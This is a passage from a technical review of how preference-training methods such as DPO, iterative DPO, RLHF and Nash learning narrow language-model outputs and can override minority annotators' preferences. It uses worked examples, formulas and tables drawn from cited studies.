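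Results for other open models are mixed. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Liu found SFT preserved variety, while DPO clearly reduced it. After preference training, answers to 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, all had the same meaning. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) found that SFT changed little in an earlier OLMo model, while DPO made its sentence structures less varied and its vocabulary more varied.

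*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) links the narrowing in Tülu 3.1 to the last stage of training, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The model's internal representations became more varied during SFT and DPO, then less varied during reinforcement learning. With 256 attempts at each problem, the final model did worse on a mathematics test than the DPO checkpoint it had started from.

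### Varied wording and varied viewpoints

A model can use many different words to say the same thing. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues' measure of varied phrasing rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while their measure of varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A judge model still preferred the Think stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

Answers that this measure rates as similar in meaning may also express different opinions. On PRISM, Think lost 78% of its variety in meaning, but its answers still contradicted one another more than they agreed, according to a model trained to detect contradictions. Instruct's answers no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions came from different viewpoints or from incoherence, or which viewpoints had disappeared.

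Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured opinions more directly. They trained Llama-3 and Qwen3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and saved checkpoints throughout. GPT-4o classified the models' answers to 550 questions, on topics such as abortion and immigration, as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Most of the change happened during SFT and depended on the dataset. On immigration, training Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points. Training it on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points. DPO on UltraFeedback then changed the share of each stance by at most 13 points on the three tabulated topics. It made answers on all three less neutral, which would be unexpected if DPO always strengthened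 the most common response.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small effect to the data, in which the two answers in a comparison usually took similar positions and differed mainly in style. To test this, they created pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answer was always preferred, DPO raised Llama-3-3B's support on immigration by 53 points, while PPO hardly changed it with the same data. When the opposing answer was always preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition, because SFT had made opposing answers rare.

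DPO can therefore change a model's opinions a great deal, but it may change them little when trained on ordinary comparisons. The test used unanimous labels, so it doesn't show how DPO would treat the preferences of a real minority. Bhatia and colleagues also report that a smaller $\beta$ kept DPO closer to the reference policy, the opposite of what the formula for the optimum predicts. Because $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient, a smaller $\beta$ may have slowed training and left their runs well short of the optimum. If developers' runs also stop well short of it, the formula exaggerates how much released models sharpen.

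### A preference for familiar text

Even a perfect preference model may narrow a model's answers if annotators like familiar text. The 2025 paper that introduced Verbalized Sampling calls this tendency typicality bias. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), that paper found that annotators tend to favour answers to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

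Suppose two answers are equally good, but the reference policy gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. If familiarity leads 55% of annotators to choose the more common answer, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ gives it 92%. The annotators are almost evenly split, but DPO multiplies their small bias and adds it to the reference policy's existing preference. No group of people favours the less common answer, so a survey of annotators would not find an ignored minority.

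AI judges can introduce biases of their own. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgements for each of several hundred answers and pairs of answers. Reward models and AI judges matched the average human rating less closely when people disagreed or rated the answers similarly. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because answers with similar ratings leave little variation to predict. Still, a developer who uses such a judge to label DPO data gets the least reliable labels on the questions where people's preferences differ most.

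*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that SFT can also leave answers too similar or too varied compared with the target, depending on the model and dataset. Karouzos and colleagues cite evidence that chat templates, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, reduce variety. A system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, could also reduce variety without any training.

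Verbalized Sampling also works through the prompt. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the user asks for, say, five jokes with a probability for each, and draws one according to those probabilities. The stated probabilities may not be essential, since asking for many answers at once worked about as well in the tests reported in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026). Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety.

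If a different prompt brings back missing answers, training has made them rare without erasing them. Karouzos and colleagues nevertheless conclude that changes at inference time can't solve the problem alone. They tested this by stopping the Think models from reasoning before they answered, which did not restore variety. They did not try asking for several different answers at once.

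## Does online training protect minority preferences?

DPO can lose a minority's preference because no answer in the dataset expresses it, or because the majority's labels outweigh the minority's. Online training can supply missing answers, but only those that the policy is likely to write. In Zhang, Milli and colleagues' experiments, for example, independently sampled answers rarely expressed traditional values, so more independent sampling would add few answers that people with those values would choose.

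Online training doesn't stop the majority from outvoting the minority if a single reward model labels the new answers. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B. A reward model fitted to their labels scores A higher by 0.41, which preserves the size of the majority. But iterative DPO records the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one, so A wins every new comparison with B, even though B won 40% of the original ones. Mistral's online DPO, which doesn't pick a winner, would keep the 60 to 40 split, though a small $\beta$ would still make the trained model favour A more strongly.

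Switching to RLHF doesn't help a minority either. Swamy and colleagues proved that ideal DPO and ideal RLHF reach the same policy, and Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that this remains true when users want different things. Both methods maximise one reward fitted to everyone's labels, though they can reach different policies when the policy is not flexible enough to represent the optimum. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which DPO lowers the average reward even with unlimited comparisons, while RLHF with an accurate reward model would raise it. This is a reason to prefer RLHF for maximising a shared reward, but not for protecting minority preferences.

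### Training on the model's own output

Iterative training creates a loop, because the policy writes the answers for the next round and may also become the next reference. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* analyses this loop with two settings. Let $s$ be the share of compared answers that come from the current policy, while the rest come from a fixed source. Let $\rho$ measure how closely the reference follows the policy. At $\rho=0$ the original reference stays in place, and at $\rho=1$ the latest policy replaces it. If $\hat r_t$ is the reward that DPO fits in round $t$, the next policy is

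$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)^{\rho}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1-\rho}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat r_t(y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

With two possible answers, the fitted reward gap depends only on how people's labels split, so it is the same in every round. The table shows the model's probability of giving answer A if 60% of people prefer A, people label the answers in every round, $\beta=1$, and the original reference model gives both answers equal probability.

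| Round | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 65% | 68% | 69% |
| 3 | 60% | 67% | 75% | 77% |
| 10 | 60% | 69% | 93% | 98% |

At $\rho=1$, each round at $\beta=1$ multiplies A's odds by 1.5, so ten rounds raise them as much as one round at $\beta=0.1$. With a smaller $\rho$, A's odds level off at the value a single round would reach with $\beta(1-\rho)$ in place of $\beta$. For $\beta=1$ and $\rho=0.9$, A's probability therefore also levels off at 98%. The majority preference becomes a near certainty even though people's opinions never change and every label is honest.

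*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves a similar result for more answers when preferences are strongly transitive. This means that the answers can be ranked, and that a higher answer's lead over a lower one is at least as large as the lead between any two neighbouring answers from one to the other. At $\rho=1$, the top answer's probability approaches 100%. At a smaller $\rho$, it stays below 100%, but gets as close as you like if $\beta(1-\rho)$ is small enough. The paper concludes that a more diverse reference can't fundamentally prevent concentration in the long run. In the two-answer case, this is true only at $\rho=1$. With a smaller $\rho$, the reference model's odds remain a factor in the final odds, so a reference that leans towards the minority's answer still helps.

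### When the choice of answers matters

The share $s$ had no effect in the table. The paper proves that DPO's solution depends on which answers people compare unless the population's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. When they don't, each round changes the comparisons, which changes the fitted rewards.

In the colour example, three of five people put blue first, but everyone prefers red to green. With equal sampling at $\beta=1$, DPO gave red 51%, blue 38% and green 11%. If all answers in the next round come from this policy and the reference stays fixed, green drops from a third of the alternatives to 11%. Red then gains less from beating green, and the second round gives red 41%, blue 50% and green 9%. The third gives red 39%, blue 49% and green 12%. Online sampling has corrected a fault, since blue beats both other colours in a majority vote and now ranks first. But the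 gain goes to the three people who want blue, and if the reference also followed the policy, blue's share would eventually approach 100%.

Sampling can also widen the gap between answers without changing their order. Under IPO, an answer's reward is its average win rate against the sampled answers. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and both always beat a large set of useless answers. If useless answers make up 90% of the samples and A and B 5% each, their average win rates are 95.5% and 94.5%. If the policy stops writing useless answers and samples A and B equally often, the win rates become 55% and 45%. With IPO's $\tau=0.1$ and a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, A's share of their combined probability rises from 52% to 73%. For strongly transitive preferences, the paper proves that sampling more of the better answers widens such gaps under IPO when there are a few good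 answers and many bad ones. For DPO, it proves only a weaker result about small changes in sampling, and the effect disappears when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

### Cycles between groups

If three equal groups rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. When the policy writes A most often, C wins most comparisons and becomes more common in the next round. B then gains because it beats C, and A returns because it beats B.

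The appendix to *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* gives a condition under which DPO keeps oscillating instead of settling on equal shares. If $p$ is the majority in each comparison and the reference and the fixed source are both even, the condition is

$$\rho^2+\frac{16}{3}\Big(\frac{(p-\tfrac12)\,s}{\beta}\Big)^2>1$$

With $p=2/3$, $\beta=0.1$ and a fixed reference, oscillation begins when more than about 26% of the answers come from the current policy. At $\beta=1$ with a fixed reference, it never begins. During an oscillation, the group the model serves best depends on the round in which the developer stops training.

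A larger $\beta$, more answers from a fixed source and a reference closer to the original all make the loop more stable. The paper proves that DPO converges from any starting policy if

$$\rho+\frac{s}{\beta\,m^2\,\sigma'(B)}<1$$

Here $m$ is the lower bound that the fixed source places on the probability of sampling any answer, $B$ is the largest gap between fitted rewards that can arise during training, and $\sigma'(B)$ is the slope of the logistic function at that gap, which is at most 1/4. When the fixed source produces four answers equally often, with $s=0.5$ and a fixed reference, the condition requires a $\beta$ above 128, which nobody uses in training. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, since the two-answer loop above converges at any $\beta$ when $\rho$ is below 1.

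The paper's experiments use HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each prompt, the researchers took four answers, picked one of the five qualities at random for each pair, and turned the difference in scores into a preference probability. This produced 118 sets of preferences with cycles and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. The researchers then applied the update formulas for 3,000 rounds. For IPO, raising $\rho$ or $s/\tau$ made the cyclic cases swing more widely on average and the transitive ones collapse towards a single answer.

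These results were calculated from preference tables, without training a language model. Few developers would run close to 3,000 rounds. The cycles also come from switching between qualities at random, and only 118 of 7,497 prompts produced a cycle. The experiments therefore don't show how often disagreement between groups would cause oscillation.

### How much average utility can training lose?

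Gölz and colleagues ask whether DPO and RLHF serve people well on average, which a method could do even while neglecting a minority. In their model, each user has a utility $u(y)$ between 0 and 1 for every answer $y$, and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(k(u(y)-u(y'))\big)$, where $k$ measures how consistently people choose. At $k=4.6$, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the worse one 1% of the time.

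Let $U(\pi)$ be the average utility of a policy's answers over all users, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that a method learns from unlimited comparisons. The method's distortion is

$$\sup\;\frac{\max_{\pi:\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]\le\varepsilon}U(\pi)}{U(\hat\pi)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits how far any policy may move from the reference, and the supremum (sup) takes the worst case over populations, reference policies and limits. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the method may achieve only half the best possible average.

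Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose 19% of people value answer A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. At $k=4.6$, the minority chooses A nearly always and the majority rejects it only 61% of the time, so every pair of answers splits the labels almost exactly evenly. A has an average utility of 0.19 and every other answer 0.08, but nothing in the labels distinguishes A. If each person labels only one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

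$$D(k)=\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

which is 2.34 at $k=4.6$ and close to $k/2$ when $k$ is large.

DPO and RLHF can do much worse because their fitted rewards depend on which pairs people compare. The table shows a small example based on Gölz and colleagues' proof, again with $k=4.6$.

| Answer | Utility, 95% of people | Utility, 5% of people | Average utility | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
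| A | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 5.0% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 5.9% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | – |

People choose A over B about 70% of the time. But if C appears in the dataset 100 times as often as either, comparisons with C determine the fitted rewards, and B gets a higher reward than A. This does little harm if the policy can answer C. If the reference model almost never writes C and the limit on KL divergence keeps it rare, the policy's main options are A and B, and it shifts towards B, whose average utility is a quarter of A's. Here DPO neglects the 95%, so its faults don't always favour the majority.

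Training on fresh answers addresses the cause of this failure. If the compared answers came from a policy that almost never produces C, most useful comparisons would be between A and B, and A would win. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the reference policy generates the compared answers. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study this mismatch between the training data and the reference model's answers, and analyse RLHF with clipped rewards. They call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in the paper's subtitle.

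### Nash learning as an alternative

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single reward with a model that estimates the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one answer to another. This model can represent cyclic preferences. Training is a game in which two policies each generate an answer, and each policy's payoff is the probability that its answer is preferred. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a policy whose answers no opponent's answers are preferred to more than half the time. In practice, each policy's payoff also includes a KL penalty for diverging from the reference policy, which makes the equilibrium unique.

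Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the current policy against a mixture of itself and the initial policy. They prove that it converges to the equilibrium in the simplified case where each answer has its own parameter. In the three-group cycle, when the reference policy gives each answer equal probability, the equilibrium also gives each answer a third of the probability.

Nash learning has the lowest possible worst-case distortion. The proof uses a bound on the logistic function. For any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

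$$\sigma\big(k(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12\;\le\;k\Big(\frac{u}{4}-\ell v\Big),\qquad \ell=\frac{\sigma(k)-\tfrac12}{k}$$

The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with any permitted opponent, including the policy $\pi^*$ with the highest average utility. Averaging the bound over users and both policies' answers therefore gives $0\le U(\pi_{\mathrm{Nash}})/4-\ell\,U(\pi^*)$, so the ratio $U(\pi^*)/U(\pi_{\mathrm{Nash}})$ is at most $1/(4\ell)$, which equals $D(k)$.

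| Method | Distortion with no KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | D(k) | D(k) |
| RLHF and DPO | above D(k), at most D(k)²; at least about k when k is large | can grow exponentially with k |

The table's entries for RLHF and DPO assume that the two answers in each pair are independent draws from the same distribution. If they are not, the distortion with a KL limit can be arbitrarily large for any $k$. Iterative DPO pairs the best and worst of several answers, which are not independent draws, so the table's upper bound doesn't apply to it. Nash learning keeps its guarantee however the pairs are chosen, as long as every pair is sometimes compared. It uses each pair's actual win rate, and how often a pair is compared affects only how precisely that rate can be estimated.

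### A good average can leave a minority with nothing

At $k=4.6$, Nash learning guarantees 43% of the best achievable average utility, but the guarantee doesn't cover how that utility is distributed among people. If 90% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 10% value them the opposite way, always answering A gives the highest possible average and a distortion of 1, but the minority gets nothing. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) makes the same distinction and studies the effects on individual participants and groups instead of the aggregate. Gölz and colleagues also call high average utility necessary but not sufficient.

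Nash learning can itself exaggerate a majority preference. If 60% of people prefer A to B, A wins against any mixture of the two, so without a KL penalty the equilibrium policy always answers A. With a KL penalty and a reference policy that gives A and B equal probability, A's odds are the same as under IPO with an equally strong penalty, so A is still nearly certain when the penalty is weak.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured the effect on groups. They simulated one comparison per person from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, then tested the learned policies on the ratings of people left out of training. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 played different personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" For each group, they divided the utility its members would get from the best single policy for that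 group by the utility they received. The table shows the average result for the worst-off group.

| Method | How it chose pairs | Coffee | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities, no training | – | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Nash learning, one policy for all | At random | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Their method, one policy for all | One answer from the current policy | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Their method, using group membership | One answer from the current policy | 1.08 | 1.07 |

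On the coffee ratings, both methods that used one policy for everyone gave the population higher average utility than a random coffee, but gave several groups lower utility. The worst-off group would have done better with no training. Choosing pairs with the current policy made little difference, but knowing people's groups made a large difference. Random answers did badly in the second study partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

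Brodkey and colleagues call both studies exploratory. They chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at part of the data, and choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among all the texts a language model could write. The results still show that a worst-case bound is a poor guide to typical data. In these tests people always chose what they rated higher, which makes both $k$ and the theoretical bound infinite, but the worst-off group's measured distortion under Nash learning was only 1.28 and 1.36.

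### Asking different people

Online collection could protect minority preferences better if people labelled the new answers and the developer chose whom to ask. A fixed reward model can only extend the old annotators' preferences to new answers. New annotators, including people whom the first round missed, could object to an answer that the original dataset never contained.

Asking annotators about answers that the policy currently writes also reduces the number of comparisons needed. In Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee, the number needed for a given accuracy is proportional to $n-1$ for $n$ possible answers if one answer in each pair comes from the current policy, and to $n(n-1)/2$ if pairs are random. For 100 answers, these factors are 99 and 4,950. The guarantee for a group depends mainly on how many comparisons its own members provide. If annotators are recruited at random, a group that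 makes up 5% of users therefore needs about 20 times as many comparisons in total as the whole population does for the same accuracy. Recruiting more of the group's members would reduce that total.

Recruiting varied annotators does not by itself protect minority preferences if all their labels go into one reward. With 60 people who prefer A and 40 who prefer B, the labels split 60 to 40 in every round, however different the annotators are in other respects. Recruiting 50 of each would stop DPO from favouring A, but only because the developer has chosen to give the smaller group more weight.

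Asking each person about several pairs of answers, rather than one, could reveal more. In the example where 19% of people strongly want A, someone who chooses A over one answer is more likely than average to choose it over another, so the proof that no method can identify A no longer applies. Gölz and colleagues show that even with this data, Nash learning and RLHF can't beat the bound, because they use only the win rate for each pair and not who gave each label.

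## What must be recorded about annotators to recover minority preferences?

Asking the right people helps a minority only if the labels show what its members want and how strongly. Labels that record only the winning answer often don't show this. In the earlier example, 90% of people slightly prefer the second of two answers and the other 10% find it offensive, so the second answer wins 56% of the labels. It would win the same share if everyone preferred it by 0.24.

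| Population | Reward gap in favour of the second answer | Labels for the second answer | Average reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | +0.5 for 90%, −10.5 for 10% | 56% | −0.60 |
| United | +0.24 for everyone | 56% | +0.24 |

With $\beta=1$ and a reference policy that gives each answer equal probability, DPO gives the second answer a probability of 56% for both populations. This policy maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty for the united population, but the policy that does so for the divided population gives the second answer only 35%. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because both populations would still produce the same data.

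### What anonymous labels can't show

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably rank answers by average reward from anonymous comparisons. The result requires at least two answers, at least two user types, and choice probabilities that change continuously with the reward gap. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved a version for two answers and two types of people who always choose what they value more. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang then extended that version to the Bradley-Terry model.

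One of the proofs concentrates the same average preference in fewer and fewer people. If everyone prefers A to B by 1, A wins 73% of the labels. If 10% of people prefer A by 10 and the rest are indifferent, the average preference is still 1, but A wins only 55%. If 1% prefer A by 100 and the rest are indifferent, A wins 50.5%. The same construction works for B, so for any fixed number of labels, there are populations with opposite average preferences whose data are almost identical. A method that must work for all of them can do no better than guess which option people prefer on average.

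The proof uses ever more extreme preferences, but the table shows that one strong objection among ten people is enough to hide the average.

### Two labels from the same person

The two populations in the table can be told apart if each person judges the pair twice and the two choices are independent. In the united population, a person's two choices agree 51% of the time. In the divided one, they agree 58% of the time, because the people who object reject the second answer both times. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) likewise proves that anonymous choices between two answers identify only the overall direction of preference, and that repeated labels from the same annotator provide some of the missing information. Letting annotators abstain provides more of it.

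Shirali and colleagues use linked labels to correct DPO. Let $h$ be the implicit reward of A minus that of B, and $V$ the variance of the reward gap across people. DPO predicts that A wins a share $\sigma(h)$ of the labels. The corrected prediction adds the next non-zero term of a Taylor expansion around the average gap:

$$\sigma(h)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\sigma''(h)\,V$$

The second derivative $\sigma''$ measures how the logistic function bends. It is negative when $h$ is positive, so the correction predicts a share closer to 50% than DPO does for the same gap. Training then has to make $h$ larger to match the recorded labels. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives ordinary DPO, and $\alpha=1$ is the theoretically recommended value.

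The variance comes from two probabilities. $J_1$ is the chance that a random person would choose A both times, and $J_2$ is the chance that they would choose A and then B:

$$V\approx\frac{J_1-(J_1+J_2)^2}{\sigma'(h)^2}$$

The sum $J_1+J_2$ is A's share of the labels, so the numerator is the variance of people's choice probabilities. Dividing by the squared slope of the logistic function converts that variance into a variance of reward gaps.

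Suppose half of all people prefer A by 2 and the other half are indifferent. The average gap is 1, but A gets 69% of the labels, so DPO fits a gap of 0.80. With $J_1=0.5129$ and $J_2=0.1775$, the numerator is $0.5129-0.6904^2\approx 0.036$. The squared slope at a gap of 1 is 0.0387, so the estimated variance is 0.94, close to the true value of 1. The correction raises the fitted gap to 1.01.

People don't have to judge the same pair twice. Shirali and colleagues train a separate model on two different comparisons by the same person to predict whether that person chose the second answer in both. They apply this model to two copies of one comparison to get $J_1$ and $J_2$. The model must generalise well for this to work, since it may never have seen a repeated comparison in training.

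The correction works poorly when a few people feel very strongly. In the divided population, the true variance is 10.9, but the formula gives only 0.67 because the objectors' choices are already as one-sided as they can be. At $\alpha=1$, the corrected gap is 0.28, compared with 0.24 under DPO and a true average of −0.60. Two linked labels distinguish the populations, but this way of using them moves the policy slightly in the wrong direction.

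On Shirali and colleagues' problem with 40 answers in a circle, the corrected version of DPO at $\alpha=1$ favoured the two outer answers, which had the highest average reward, whereas ordinary DPO had preferred the middle ones. Larger values of $\alpha$ brought the policy even closer to the optimum.

### One label from every type

With more information, a loss can be consistent, meaning that it leads to the policy with the highest average reward (minus the KL penalty) as the data grow. Suppose there are $n$ equally large user types and one member of each labels every comparison. If $g_u$ is type $u$'s reward gap in favour of A, the chance that all of them choose A, given that they all agree, is

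$$\frac{\prod_u\sigma(g_u)}{\prod_u\sigma(g_u)+\prod_u\sigma(-g_u)}=\sigma\Big(\sum_u g_u\Big)=\sigma(n\,\bar g)$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gap. The simplification works because $\sigma(g)/\sigma(-g)=e^{g}$, so the product of these ratios depends only on the sum of the gaps. Shirali and colleagues therefore apply the loss $-\log\sigma(nh)$ to comparisons on which every type chose A, do the same in reverse for B, and ignore all others.

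In an earlier example, half of all people prefer A by 4 and half prefer B by 1. The average gap is 1.5 in favour of A, but DPO learns a gap of 0.51 from the labels. If each comparison were labelled by two annotators, one from each half, both would choose A 26.4% of the time and both would choose B 1.3% of the time. The ratio of these is about 20, or $e^{3}$, and half the exponent is 1.5, the correct average gap. But the annotators would disagree on the other 72% of comparisons, and the loss would not use them.

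The method also depends on rare choices, since both annotators choose B only when someone who strongly prefers A picks B anyway. Careless mistakes can therefore greatly distort the estimated average, which would fall from 1.5 to 0.88 if 5% of labels were accidentally reversed.

Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of annotator, no consistent loss can use the divided votes. The proof assumes that preferences follow Bradley-Terry and that the loss depends on the prompt and answers only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference. For example, with four types, everyone in one population might be indifferent between A and B, while in another population one type prefers A by 3 and the other three prefer B by 1. The average gap between A and B is zero in both populations, so the loss should favour neither answer.

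| Votes of the four types | Everyone indifferent | One for A by 3, three for B by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous votes that favour A | 50% | 50% |
| Three-to-one votes that favour A | 50% | 28% |

Unanimous votes give the right result for both populations. A model trained with a loss that also counted three-to-one votes for the majority side would learn to prefer B in the second population. The general proof shows that no set of non-zero weights on the divided votes can be right for every population with the same average, even if the loss treats each combination of votes differently.

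Developers can avoid this waste by training a reward model for each annotator type, averaging the models' rewards, and using the average to relabel the comparisons before running DPO. Every label then helps train one of the reward models. This requires an additional model for each type, and each type's reward must be learnable from that type's labels alone. The new labels should record how strong the average preference is. If they recorded only the better answer, the labels for each pair would be unanimous and cause extreme sharpening.

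### A test with simulated length preferences

Shirali and colleagues tested the consistent loss by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on Anthropic's dialogue data. They replaced the human labels with choices by three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length conversations respectively. The table shows how often each model ranked two test answers in the same order as the true average reward.

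| Training data | Reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| One label from a random type | 89.6% | 67.4% |
| Unanimous labels from all three types | 93.9% | 71.7% |

Both gains were 4.3 percentage points. However, when the three simulated types disagreed on a comparison, the researchers drew new labels from them until all three agreed, so every comparison remained in the dataset. Real annotators would have to answer the same question repeatedly, and might give the same answer each time. The test therefore shows that unanimous labels provide a better training signal, but not that a developer with a fixed budget should collect them.

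The choice of model also affected accuracy far more than the extra information did. A reward model trained on anonymous labels was almost 18 points more accurate than DPO trained on unanimous labels. This is consistent with Swamy and colleagues' finding that separate reward models learn more than policies do from the same comparisons.

### Choosing among three answers

Changing the type of question can reveal hidden types of people even when each person answers only once. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's known features, such as relevance and style. If half of people have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, the labels for every pair of answers split evenly however strong the preferences are, so comparisons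 between two answers can't identify the types.

Suppose instead that people pick their favourite of three answers, choosing each with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. In each of the three populations below, every pairwise comparison splits evenly, but the three-way choices differ.

| Rewards for A, B and C | Choose A | Choose B | Choose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 for everyone | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
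| 1, 0, −1 for half; −1, 0, 1 for half | 37.8% | 24.5% | 37.8% |
| 2, 0, −2 for half; −2, 0, 2 for half | 44.1% | 11.7% | 44.1% |

The stronger the opposing preferences, the fewer people choose the compromise, B. Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem that Fox and colleagues proved in econometrics in 2012, which shows that choices among at least three options determine the whole distribution of weights. The theorem has several conditions:

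- Rewards must be linear in the features.
- The distribution of weights must not have tails so heavy that its moments grow too fast, which common distributions such as the normal satisfy.
- The features must vary freely in a region around zero.
- The answers that people see must not depend on their preferences.

The last condition would fail if, for example, people wrote their own prompts and different types of people asked about different things. The theorem also assumes unlimited users, so it doesn't show how many a developer would need.

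Comparisons between two answers can also identify a person's weights if that person makes enough comparisons. Each comparison constrains only one combination of features, so the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of features, which could be in the thousands for a language model.

Anonymous comparisons can also be enough under other assumptions. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) reports that if there are exactly two user types and people compare every pair from at least five answers, the win rates generally determine both types' rewards. This is plausible because there are then more win rates than unknowns. With $n$ answers, the $2n-1$ unknowns are the $n-1$ reward gaps for each type and the types' relative size. Four answers give 6 win rates for 7 unknowns, while five give 10 for 9. The result allows exceptions that are a negligible share of all possible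 rewards, in the sense defined in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022). One exception is two equally large types with exactly opposite preferences. A typical DPO dataset doesn't meet the conditions because it has only two answers per prompt.

Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with different personalities who chose among three phrases to describe themselves. Two personalities, each 30% of the population, had exactly opposite preferences, and a third made up the remaining 40%. Each user made one choice. The researchers then used an algorithm called EM-DPO to try to identify the personality types and train a model for each. The table shows how often the best model for each personality predicted its choices.

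| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two answers | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three answers | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate DPO models, true types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices improved predictions for the two opposing personalities, as the theory suggests, but made them slightly worse for the third. Some of the gain may have come from having more data per user, since a choice among three answers reveals more than a choice between two. Knowing the true types helped far more than three-way choices did.

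### Who the annotators are

Asking annotators better questions can't recover the preferences of people who never take part. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, choose annotators by sortition, the random selection used for citizens' assemblies. Their method, Democratic Preference Optimization, starts with a pool of raters and sets quotas for seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. It then selects panels that meet the quotas, using a lottery that gives the least likely rater the highest possible chance of being chosen.

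The Hard Panel version draws one panel and trains DPO only on its members' comparisons. The Soft Panel version keeps everyone but weights each rater by their chance of selection. If $a_i$ is that chance, $L_i$ the average DPO loss on rater $i$'s comparisons and $k$ the panel size, the Soft Panel loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{soft}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i a_i L_i$$

This equals the Hard Panel loss averaged over all panels the lottery could draw. Suppose a group makes up 10 of 100 raters but 20% of the population. A panel of 20 must include four raters from the group, so each has a 40% chance of selection, compared with about 18% for everyone else. Weighting raters by these chances raises the group's influence from 10% to 20%. Dividing each rater's loss by their number of comparisons also prevents the most active raters from dominating.

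Sana and colleagues tested both versions on PRISM, using 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 raters, and set the quotas to match American adults. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and had GPT-5.2 rank the resulting models' answers by how well they followed 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. The model trained equally on all raters lost to the Hard Panel model in 61.8% of rankings and to the Soft Panel model in 52.0%. The Hard Panel model also won 57.6% of the time against a model trained on PRISM's representative American sample of 230 raters.

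The Hard Panel's larger lead is hard to attribute to representativeness, because the Soft Panel has the same loss on average. The experiment used only one panel of 145 raters, who may have been unusual. The panel supplied just 5,737 comparisons, which training repeated about 20 times to match the number of steps for the full dataset. When the researchers shortened training so that the models changed by similar amounts, the order stayed the same and the gaps narrowed a little. Training on a random panel of the same size would have been a better check. Although the quotas described Americans, only 56 of the 145 raters were in the study's American sample.

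Even a perfectly representative panel doesn't prevent sharpening, because DPO still fits one reward to its votes.

### Whose labels to pay for

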